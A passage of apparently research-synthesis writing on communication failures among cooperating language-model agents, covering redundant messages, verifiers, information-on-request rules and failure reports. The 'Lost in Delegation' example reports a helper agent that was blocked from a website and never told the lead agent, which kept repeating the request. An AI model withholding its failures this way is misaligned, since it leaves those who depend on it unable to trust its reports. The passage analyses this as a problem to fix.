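In the block game, Directors described finished work, copied one another and repeated instructions that had failed. Tracking what the listener knows can reduce descriptions of finished work. In the drone study, 24.5% of the standard assistant's full alerts were about a problem the user had already dealt with, compared with 6.2% of the planner's.

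Peng and colleagues measured a problem similar to copying, in which an agent shares a fact that its partner already has. When agents could share and ask freely, the verifier reduced the proportion of fact-sharing messages that were redundant from 59.9% to 39.4%. The games also became shorter, so the number of redundant messages fell by about half, from roughly 940 to 470 over 300 games. The verifier probably missed many of the rest because the model generated its four candidates with little randomness, so they would often have been four versions of the same message.

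Letting agents share information only when asked prevented redundant messages much better, keeping them below 1% of the total even without the verifier. But these agents solved fewer puzzles than those that could also volunteer information, so a rule against unrequested messages can suppress useful ones too.

Anthropic's experience suggests that clear task boundaries should also stop helpers from duplicating each other's work, but Anthropic gives no measured comparison. ToM2Vec may similarly reduce duplication. Sivakumaran and colleagues give the example of two untrained cooks who both decide to fetch a dish, but they report game scores, not how often the cooks duplicated work.

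A speaker that reissues a failed instruction may not know that it failed. *Lost in Delegation* describes a lead agent that asked a helper to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules against automated access stopped the helper from opening the page, but the helper did not report this. The lead kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle.

The helper has to report what it tried and why it failed. Letting both agents see the same files or the same board may not fix the problem, since the Directors could already see the board. AOrchestra's helpers return error messages or logs when they fail, but Ruan and colleagues' overall scores do not show how much the logs contribute.

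Failure reports are therefore a plausible remedy and easy to try. In the orange-block deadlock, the Directors could have learned from the reason for the rejection that they had the wrong layer, though they might have ignored it. Researchers could test whether the reports help by running the same CRAFT games with and without them and counting how often the Directors repeat a rejected request.
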